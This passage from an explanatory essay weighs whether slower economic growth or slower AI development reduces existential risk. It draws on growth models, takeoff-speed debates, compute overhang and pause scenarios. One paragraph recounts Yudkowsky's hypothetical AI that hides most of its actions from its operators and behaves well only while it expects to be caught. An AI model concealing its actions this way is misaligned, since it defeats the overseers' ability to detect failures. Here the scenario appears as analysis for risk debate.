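*X* is lowest when *s* is one half. Halving the pace would reduce *X* from 0.5 to 0.4 and raise the chance of survival from 61% to 67%. Slowing to a tenth of today's pace would raise *X* to 1.04, because the world would spend so long exposed to its existing dangers. If the two totals, 0.1 and 0.4, were swapped, the safest pace would be twice today's. Nobody has measured these totals, so the formula can't show whether the world is moving too fast or too slowly.

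The state-risk result also requires every technology that affects the danger, including protective ones such as vaccines, to speed up in the same proportion. In slides for a 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where this fails. Advancing technology makes the world more dangerous, while protective measures improve on a fixed schedule. After *t* years, technology has reached (1 + *t*)^*k*, and protection has reduced the danger by a factor of (1 + *t*)². If *k* is one half, total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology accelerates so that *k* is more than 1, total risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

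This is very close to Yudkowsky's argument about serial research. The theorem about state risk does not refute him, because it applies to neutral acceleration and he was arguing that growth is not neutral.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The state-risk argument gives no reason to expect that the world will ever become safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to give one in a paper he began as a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, under Trammell's supervision. He asked for comments on the first draft in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum.

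In Aschenbrenner's draft, some people produce or invent consumer goods, and others produce or invent safety, which includes everything from pollution controls to laboratory protection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ *C*^ε *H*^(−β)

where *C* is total consumption, *H* is total safety, and δ̄ is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption increases danger, and β how strongly safety reduces it. If both sectors double in size, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). When β is larger, danger fades as the economy grows, even if society always spends the same share of its income on safety. When ε is larger, a fixed share is not enough and the danger keeps rising.

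But the share need not stay fixed. As people get richer, they become willing to give up a larger part of their income to avoid dying, because a second car adds less to their lives than the first did and a longer life is worth more when they have more to enjoy. If ε is only moderately larger than β, the hazard rate rises while society is too poor to care much about safety and falls once it is rich enough. Aschenbrenner called this an existential risk "Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Other economists had already found that pollution can follow the same path.

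People in the model will spend on safety to protect their own future consumption, even if they don't care about distant generations. Faster growth increases danger at first, but it also leads society to spend heavily on safety sooner. If ε is much larger than β and research yields too little, catastrophe is inevitable.

According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considered this the best argument that the present dangers are temporary. But he objected that the draft treats consumption as the source of danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. A society that invents a way to make deadly viruses is in danger even if it consumes very little.

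Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version makes the hazard rate depend on technology, and they think this answers Thorstad's criticism. In the version of December 2024, *A* is now the most that society could consume with its technology, and *x* is the fraction that it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous products or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

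δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β

with β greater than α, so society can always reduce the danger by holding consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety. A planner chooses *x* to give people the best lives overall, and may care less about the future than the present.

The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise people value extra consumption too much to ever reduce the danger fast enough.

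Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with 2% growth and a γ of 1.5. They start in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and set the present hazard rate at 0.1% a year. The rate rises by 2% a year until about 2049, when society starts making sacrifices for safety, and eventually falls by 0.4% a year. The chance of surviving from the present onwards is about 65%. They acknowledge that it is unappealing for the simulated society to do nothing for safety while the danger is rising. A small change to the formula would remove this feature without affecting the long run.

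The same simulation gives a rough answer to Yudkowsky's question about 1% and 4% growth. At 4%, the world would spend half as long at each level of technology as it would at 2%, and its chance of survival would rise from 65% to at least 81%. At 1%, it would spend twice as long, and its chance would fall to at most 42%. The gap would be wider than these bounds suggest, because a planner who expects a richer future has more reason to protect it now. The effect is large but builds up over centuries. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

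### How fast is safest?

The argument has become more cautious since 2024. The 2024 working paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that accelerating all technology reduces the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, unless policy fails badly or acceleration is itself dangerous. The version of December 2025 instead asks which growth rate would minimise total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Above it, they have to choose. (A further version followed on 5 January 2026, according to the references in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how quickly to develop AI.)

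2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary, includes passages from the December text. According to one, the risk-minimising growth rate may have an upper limit if running more experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM takes this as proof that caution should never mean slowing down, and applies it to online shops that cut back in uncertain markets. That goes much further than the paper. A growth rate of 1% is positive, so the world could be safest at 1% and less safe at 4%, as Yudkowsky thought. To rule that out, Trammell and Aschenbrenner would need to show that the safest rate is high in the real world, but they claim only that it "may easily be".

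Policy can make fast growth safer even when the danger comes from new technologies. In the 2024 version, once society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, brief accelerations reduce transition risk if ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. Faster growth could therefore reduce risk even if speed made experiments far more dangerous, because the planner would respond with stricter safety measures and the period of danger would be shorter.

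But this limit is probably too generous, because in the model a single sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that some precautions work like this. Testing a city's wastewater for new diseases helps no matter how many laboratories might have released one. Other precautions, such as safety equipment, are needed in each laboratory. AI safety includes both kinds. A reliable way to train honest models would help every developer, but somebody still has to test each new model.

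### Who does the planning?

Carl Shulman mainly objected that Aschenbrenner's draft treats safety policy as a decision the whole world makes together, weighing consumption against danger. In a comment reposted in leopold's thread, he wrote that this was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that made decisions this way would spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs in wars, so it would have no nuclear arsenals. It would have learned enough from earlier coronaviruses to stop COVID-19. As dangerous AI came closer, companies and countries would feel no pressure to impose risks on everyone else.

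In the real world, each country gets only a small part of the benefit from making the world safer, and politicians care more about their own careers than about catastrophes that may happen after they leave office. Growth doesn't remove these incentives. A rich country may fear conquest just as much as a poor one, and it can afford more dangerous weapons.

Someone who replied to Shulman agreed that the world spends too little on safety but thought short-sightedness mattered more than rivalry. The United States might pay ten times as much to prevent a catastrophe if it cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, and it would pay many times more than that if it cared about future Americans as much as living ones. Shulman answered that concern for the distant future can make races worse by making control of that future more attractive. When only the United States had nuclear weapons,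 some scientists argued for attacking first to prevent a lasting totalitarian world.

In his critique, written with Trammell's input, Snodin conceded that the world is probably not close to the best allocation of resources to safety, and he described the model as a best-case scenario for coordination. He thought the draft should change people's minds a bit, but not much. One conclusion he considered robust was that people have more reason to protect their future as they become better off. That conclusion is about how much they *should* spend on safety, and a rich world can still spend too little.

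Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in the 2024 version that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of growth. But they argue that anyone who thinks slower technology is safer must show that policy would fail so badly and for so long that the failure would outweigh the benefits of being richer and of getting through the dangerous period sooner. They also cite *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which suggests that policy is far from optimal. It argues that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even by the cost-benefit standards they already use for other policies.

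Some newer models replace the planner with competing companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to win, but its AI is more likely to be disastrous. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms speeds up the industry and raises the danger. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger depends on the size of the market and reverses at a critical size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, while above it they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

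So although a richer society buys more safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a richer AI industry does not always do so. Reducing the industry's funding could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on the state of the race.

### The next few decades

In 2019 a commenter called riceissa asked Aschenbrenner why the graphs in his draft covered hundreds of years. People worried about AI usually think they have 20 to 100 years before AI either destroys humanity or makes humanity safe. Over the first hundred years of one graph, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction. The commenter also asked what Aschenbrenner thought of Wei Dai's and Yudkowsky's arguments for slower growth.

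Alex HT, who was not the author, replied that the model covered danger from new products in general and did not represent AI in detail. With different numbers, he said, the curve could rise and fall within decades. But he agreed that AI could overturn the result. If it arrives in the next 50 to 100 years, he wrote, the long-term benefits of faster growth "never materialise". In response to Dai's argument, he suggested that safety depended on the resources people spent on it and not the time they had, since people in a poor and reckless world might waste the extra years. He had no strong view on Yudkowsky's argument.

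This is a serious problem for applying the model to AI. In the earlier table, the fast world was more dangerous for 50 years but safer in the end. If AI settles humanity's fate in year 50, the safer later years may never come, or may come regardless of how rich people are. The argument for growth then depends on how growth affects safety before the AI arrives.

Riceissa also doubted that a world without growth would be very dangerous. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of a man-made existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 19%. Riceissa removed the risk from unaligned AI and unforeseen technologies, reduced the risk from engineered pandemics, and estimated that a risk of between 0.3% and 4% would remain if growth stopped. Trammell replied that this comparison was misleading, because most of Ord's 19% comes from technologies that Ord expects later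 in the century. If the *current* hazard rate were 1% per century, Trammell guessed, most of it would come from existing dangers, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, so stopping growth might lower it only to about 0.8%.

Trammell was correcting a mistake about rates, but his numbers also suggest that waiting adds little risk. At 0.8% per century, twenty extra years would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The 2024 simulation uses a much higher hazard rate, 0.1% a year, at which twenty years would add about two points. On either figure, the twenty extra years that Yudkowsky wanted would be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by three percentage points. The delay would do more harm than good if it hardly helped safety research, or if stagnation made war much more likely.

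### How much danger is prosperity worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked instead how much danger people should accept from AI if it could make the economy grow extremely fast but might kill everyone. His model also has a planner, but this one can stop AI at any time, which ends the danger.

Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. People should stop running it when the value of a year of life reaches ten times annual consumption, because the 1% chance of losing that value then offsets the benefit of consuming 10% more. If a year of life is worth six times annual consumption today, the best time to stop depends on γ as follows.

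| γ | Years of AI growth | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

With a γ of 1, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but with a γ of 2 they stop taking the risk after less than five years. So a modest disagreement about the value of extra consumption changes the acceptable risk of extinction more than sevenfold.

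In this model, the total risk people take depends on the level of wealth at which they choose to stop, not on how fast AI gets them there. If AI raised growth to 20% a year and carried a 2% yearly chance of extinction, people would stop at the same level of wealth in half the time, having taken the same total risk.

The example assumes that the economy would not grow without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that explains Jones's model to non-economists, allows for growth from other sources and for a pause to work on safety. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because people who wait still get richer and may also get safer AI.

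*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares a wider range of futures. "P(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The paper studies "transformative" AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people. In the best scenario, the AI shares human goals and output grows about as fast as the supply of computers and robots, perhaps by 20% to 30% a year. In the worst scenarios, the AI takes control and humanity dies out, either at once or later, for example after the AI gains a new ability.

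Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with a realistic attitude to risk would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, even if that chance were already low. If the planner couldn't eliminate the risk, it might be better not to build the AI. This changes only if consumption can keep improving people's lives without limit, and even then the planner would pay a large amount for safety.

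In Jones's model, how much extinction risk is worth accepting depends heavily on whether there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life. With a γ of 2, and a year of life again worth six times annual consumption, even infinite consumption would make life only one-sixth better than it is today. Nobody with those preferences should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it. With a γ of 1, infinite consumption would be infinitely valuable, so almost any gamble would be worth taking.

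In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on saving a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP each year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

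In most of the cases Jones tried, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI, even if people placed no value on future generations. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year. Even at $1 million each, the roughly 1,100 people who worked at AI safety organisations in 2025 would cost $1.1 billion, though this leaves out most of the computing power that AI companies devote to safety. A country a fifth poorer than the United States could still spend far more on safety than the world does now, if its government chose to, so it wouldn't need decades more growth to afford Jones's programme.

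Jones, Growiec and Prettner seem more pessimistic about AI than Trammell and Aschenbrenner are about technology, but they are mostly comparing different choices. Jones's planner can escape the danger by stopping AI, and Growiec and Prettner's can decline to build it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner can't escape by stopping, because nuclear weapons and other existing dangers remain. With a high γ, people who already have plenty care more about staying alive than about having more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on this to make people buy safety as they get richer, while in Jones's model it makes people give up AI early.

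One can accept all of these models and still want most of the economy to grow quickly while AI advances slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their results are no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, and they support measures that, unlike a recession, are sufficiently targeted and do little to slow general progress.

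## Is a slower takeoff safer, and does slow growth produce one?

Extra years before takeoff help only if researchers can do useful safety work without dangerous systems to study. Some people would rather have the extra time *during* takeoff, with each generation of AI only a little more capable than the last. Slow economic growth might postpone takeoff without making it more gradual, and by one common definition, a slow takeoff requires very fast growth.

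### Why gradual might be safer

Developers often learn about a weakness only after people start using a model. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, for instance, the developer can train the next version to resist it. In a gradual takeoff, developers could keep making such repairs until AI is very powerful, catching each failure while it is still small enough to fix. In an abrupt takeoff, they might have to find every weakness in advance, because nobody could safely modify the finished system.

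OpenAI relied on this argument in its 2023 plan. The company wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It also wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which suggests that methods tested on much weaker systems may not work on stronger ones. It expected a gradual transition to give governments time to write rules, and people time to decide what they wanted from AI while mistakes would still do fairly little harm.

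*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* goes further, arguing that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it makes sense to give up some time beforehand to get a longer takeoff. Suppose again that safe AI requires thirty discoveries that take a year each, but that researchers can make the last ten only by studying AI close to the dangerous kind. A century of stagnation followed by a one-year takeoff would leave nine of those ten unmade. The post concedes that its premises don't settle the matter, since a long wait could bring larger gains of some other kind.

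The most extreme version of the idea is to get as close as possible to dangerous AI, then stop and do the safety work. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists this among the reasons people had given her for not slowing AI earlier. She thought many of those reasons were at least somewhat wrong. The plan depends on developers being able to stop when they get there.

### What could go wrong in a long takeoff

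Paul Christiano doubts that stopping would be easy. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed using it for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques for building it would leak or be stolen. A longer takeoff allows more time for leaks and theft, and leaves more people with powerful AI.

Suppose each holder of the technology has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. The total risk is 1% if one company has it for one year, and 63% if twenty holders have it for five years. This is a state risk, so a longer takeoff adds to it. Wide access might also have a benefit, since a model described in the discussion of *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* suggests that a large community using capable open models could itself slow takeoff.

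Yudkowsky questioned whether small failures would appear at all. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he imagined an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators. It would behave well because it expected to be caught, and its operators would be pleased. A slightly more capable AI that could hide everything would no longer have that reason to behave well. If he is right, a gradual takeoff could produce a long run of reassuring results before the first serious failure.

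He had little faith in institutions either. The COVID-19 pandemic came in fairly predictable waves, he wrote, yet American drug regulators still worked slowly, and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of their doses. OpenAI's argument depends on governments both having time to respond and using it.

### Slow takeoff, fast growth

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines slow takeoff as a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling, which needs average growth of about 9% a year, before a two-year one.

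Suppose world output grows by 3% one year, then by 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 60%, and doubles in the seventh year. This is a slow takeoff, because output nearly triples over the four years before the seventh. If output instead grows by 3% a year for six years and then doubles in the seventh, the takeoff is fast. Just before the seventh year, the slow-takeoff world is 3.1 times as rich as it was at the start, while the fast-takeoff world is only 1.2 times as rich.

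Christiano summed this up as "slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky called the phrase disingenuous because it compares the two worlds by counting back from superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the largest effects to come later, counting from now. Both descriptions can be true. Growth speeds up longer before superintelligence arrives in a slow takeoff, but superintelligence itself may be further away.

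The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will predictably take "slow" to mean longer timelines, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Christiano expected a smooth takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build AI nearly as good as superintelligence first, and expected that AI to transform the economy nearly as much. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of a human brain, but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. He also thought regulation would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, and he expected world growth to stay at about 5% until everybody suddenly died. For example, an AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save little time if approval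 still took months.

The historical record mostly fits Christiano's pattern, in which world output doubles over a given period only after doubling over a period four times as long. According to AI Impacts, the only exceptions seem to have come between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably once, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, though, and no earlier technology could do research on itself.

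"Slower takeoff is safer" and "slower growth is safer" can therefore lead to opposite policies. If a government proposed letting AI into hospitals, roads and offices as soon as it was useful, someone who wants a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense might agree, hoping that people would get used to powerful AI before anything much stronger existed. Someone who wants slow growth would object, because wide use would enrich the AI industry and bring the next generation of AI sooner. Slow growth could still be followed by a slow takeoff. An economy could grow at 1% until 2055 and then double in four years, so this could happen in Yudkowsky's preferred world, though the stagnation would not have caused the slow takeoff.

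### If training stops while chips improve

The overhang argument is the main reason to think delay could make takeoff *more* abrupt. Suppose chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, and developers spend the same amount on their largest training run each year. Call the size of that run 1 today. The table compares three scenarios for the next six years: business as usual, a ban on larger training runs that ends in year six, and a weak economy in which chips improve at half the usual rate.

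| | Chips in year six | Largest run in year five | Largest run in year six | Increase in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 8 | 5.7 | 8 | 1.4 times |
| Training ban | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 times |
| Weak economy | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 times |

When the ban ends, developers get six years of progress in chips at once, an eightfold increase in computing power. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the computing power makes time horizons 2.8 times as long, so an eightfold increase would make them about 2.5 times as long. Unused software could matter more. If researchers also found ways to double training efficiency every year during the ban, but weren't allowed to use them at full scale, the combined gain would be 512-fold, and time horizons would become about 16 times as long.

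AI is no more advanced in year six with the ban than without it, so the ban still provides six years with weaker systems. The danger is the sudden jump when the ban ends, and a government could avoid most of it by raising the permitted size in steps. The example also assumes that chips improve whether or not anyone can train on them. That was more plausible when gamers and phone makers paid for most of the progress. AI companies are now such large customers that a long ban would probably slow progress in chips too.

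An economy-wide slowdown creates little overhang if it slows chips and training together, because developers use each improvement as it arrives. But a recession may slow them unevenly. If investors abandoned AI companies while chipmakers kept improving their products for other customers, unused computing power would build up much as it does under a ban, and AI capabilities could jump when the money returned. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* lists a sudden increase in the capital available for computing among the things that could make a later takeoff more abrupt. Steady slow growth over a long period is therefore safer in this respect than a slump followed by a boom, although the economists' state-risk model implied the opposite.

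When OpenAI used the overhang argument in 2023 to favour short timelines, many readers doubted its sincerity, and some on LessWrong suspected it of rationalising what it already wanted to do. One pointed out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was later raising money to make more AI chips, which would add to the computing power he had described as a danger. Another thought that releasing ChatGPT had intensified the race between companies and so undone any benefit of short timelines for coordination. OpenAI's defenders could point to its claim that it had held back GPT-4 partly to avoid speeding up that race.

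Another objection was technical. In 2023 developers could still greatly increase their spending on computing, so an early takeoff would have started with plenty of unused capacity. The model in the backfire discussion supports this objection. It treats inefficient software as the largest overhang and the one that AI would use up fastest. If takeoff starts before investment has reached its limit, more investment beforehand makes the explosive phase significantly faster. One reason is that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that can afford a larger training run can afterwards run many more copies. Investing earlier makes no difference to the top speed only if investment would reach its limit before takeoff anyway.

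### How fast is AI moving now?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR now finds time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

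This progress is smooth but hardly slow, and it is uneven across kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing such tests is an important part of safety work, and it could lag even if progress on coding tasks looks gradual.

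Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's practical abilities are far behind what METR's results suggest. He compared time horizons extrapolated from those results with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, practical abilities would be only 18 months behind at METR's doubling rate, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

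In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside team, estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence within a year.

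Their forecasts have changed considerably. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, after METR's assessment, all the forecasters in the group thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work existing before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

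Others are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, now sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying there is "very little chance" of making the transition in a way that looks smooth. His own definition of slow takeoff would be a poor guide to such an event. With world growth at 3.0% in 2026, output could not complete a four-year doubling before a superintelligence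 built in 2027. If factories took years to build, output might still complete one afterwards, and the takeoff would count as slow even if people had lost control at its start.

### Would a weaker economy stretch takeoff out?

Once AI does most of the research on AI, the economy affects takeoff mainly through the supply of chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better software, so research output is proportional to the square root of their product. Making software progress two to three times as fast through labour alone therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times as much, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve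 times.

In the same model, halving the chips available for experiments cuts research output by 29%, and doubling AI labour would make up for the loss. But AI labour also runs on chips, so if a weak economy halved the chips for both, output would fall by half. A lasting fall of that size would roughly cancel the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic, though only a severe and prolonged slump would leave AI companies with half the chips they would otherwise have.

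What happens after that depends on whether AI can keep improving itself faster and faster with a fixed supply of chips. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the assessment shows that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. It also counts against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to cancel almost all the benefit of extra labour, since progress has already doubled without that happening. But computing power could still become the limit later, and he thinks the evidence "could go either way".

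If it does become the limit, slow growth would make takeoff more gradual as well as later. If it doesn't, takeoff in a poor world could be decades away and still happen almost as quickly as in a rich one. Davidson expects that fully automating the research would make progress two to three times as fast even without runaway acceleration, which he thinks is more than people could handle.

### Have the warnings changed anything?

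According to the case for gradualness, warnings will arrive early and people will act on them. The first prediction has held up fairly well. METR's team found the acceleration at Anthropic while people were still directing the research. OpenAI said in September that people still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Fortune, 2026). More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed had needed at least one human intervention. Nobody would have had time to collect such figures in a sudden takeoff.

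But the warnings have been hard to interpret. In February the *AI 2027* forecasters had reason to think progress was slower than their scenario, and in November they thought the acceleration was five months ahead of it. Their model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's findings. The public also cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. In a race, the details that would make a warning convincing may help competitors.

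Anthropic had at least decided in advance what would count as a warning. Its safety policy sets the threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, and its share prospectus said that the company "may imminently meet" it. Cotra thinks the company already has. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since taken some steps on its own, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out what a law to pace frontier AI should include.

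Scott Alexander anticipated the problem in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, where he compared OpenAI's 2023 plan to an imaginary statement by the oil company ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that OpenAI later stopped expecting general AI to arrive in one dramatic moment and came to see it as a series of steady improvements. Without such a moment, it is harder to say when a company should act on a promise about the future.

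The warnings have changed forecasts and some companies' precautions more than the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate of how long AI time horizons take to double has roughly halved since 2025. If a government took two years to pass a law in response, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold by then at the present rate.

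## Is it better to slow AI directly?

In 2013 Katja Grace thought that faster economic growth would make AI safer. By 2022 she wanted people who feared AI to think seriously about slowing it down. These views are compatible, because a company or government can slow dangerous AI without slowing the rest of the economy. Grace counted three things as slowing AI: cutting funding for AI in general, moving people and money from risky AI work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until researchers are confident that they are safe. Of these, a weak economy can at best cut funding.

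### Valuable technologies that people have held back

Grace thought people in AI safety had a double standard. They had spent more than a decade trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea, though her first guess was "a strong 'probably'".

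She gave examples of caution or ethics holding back valuable technologies, in reply to people who told her that technology advances whatever anyone does. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone clones people or edits their genes, even though countries have no explicit agreement against it and might gain a competitive edge from it. Commercial pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody tried hard to turn it into a drug until 1939.

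Scott Alexander had listed other reasons for doubt. A slowdown might mostly affect the United States and the most careful companies, letting reckless developers finish first. It would require coordination with countries that are hard to talk to, and it would antagonise AI researchers whose goodwill the safety community needs.

Grace replied that people often coordinate without a treaty. People everywhere avoid eating sand, for example, because they gain nothing from it. Similarly, nobody gains from building an AI that would probably kill its makers. But this deters only developers who believe their AI would probably kill them. Most expect to control what they build, and each new model can earn them money before any model is dangerous enough to kill them.

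Her examples do show that regulators and scientists have restricted particular technologies while the economy as a whole kept growing. The strep A ban also shows that such restrictions can lead to many deaths.

### A slump and a pause in the same model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled several ways of slowing AI in a group of papers dated November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. In its reference scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to cover this period and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, with half going to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

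The hazard rate per month is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*Ḟ*] *e*^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the AI's capability, *Ḟ* is how fast it is rising, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The function *h* gives the state risk of having a model of that capability in use, and *k* gives the transition risk of each further gain. Safety knowledge reduces both risks in the same proportion. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386, and half of that is state risk.

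If developers halve their pace but learn nothing extra about safety, the world spends twice as long with each dangerous model. The cumulative hazard from state risk doubles from 0.693 to 1.386, while the hazard from transition risk stays at 0.693. The total rises to 2.079 and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5%.

Now suppose they first do a year of safety research and then go at full speed. That year multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36, so total hazard falls to 0.49 and the chance of catastrophe to 39%, or 40% including the small risk during the year of waiting.

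Whether delay helps therefore depends on whether safety research continues during it, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. We can use the same equations to compare a slump with a pause. If a slump made computing power double every twelve months instead of every six, takeoff would end only four and a half months later. The delay is short because AI's growing skill at research speeds up progress more than extra chips do. Each pause in the table comes at the start of takeoff, and the laboratory follows its original path once the pause ends.

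| | Takeoff ends | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | month 18 | 75% |
| Slump that slows safety research too | month 22.5 | 81% |
| Slump during which safety research keeps its usual pace | month 22.5 | 71% |
| Pause of 4.5 months with the usual safety research | month 22.5 | 61% |
| Pause of 12 months with the usual safety research | month 30 | 40% |
| Pause of 12 months, with capability researchers' computing power moved to safety | month 30 | 15% |

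(Gan calculated the full-speed and 12-month rows. The others apply the same equations to new cases.)

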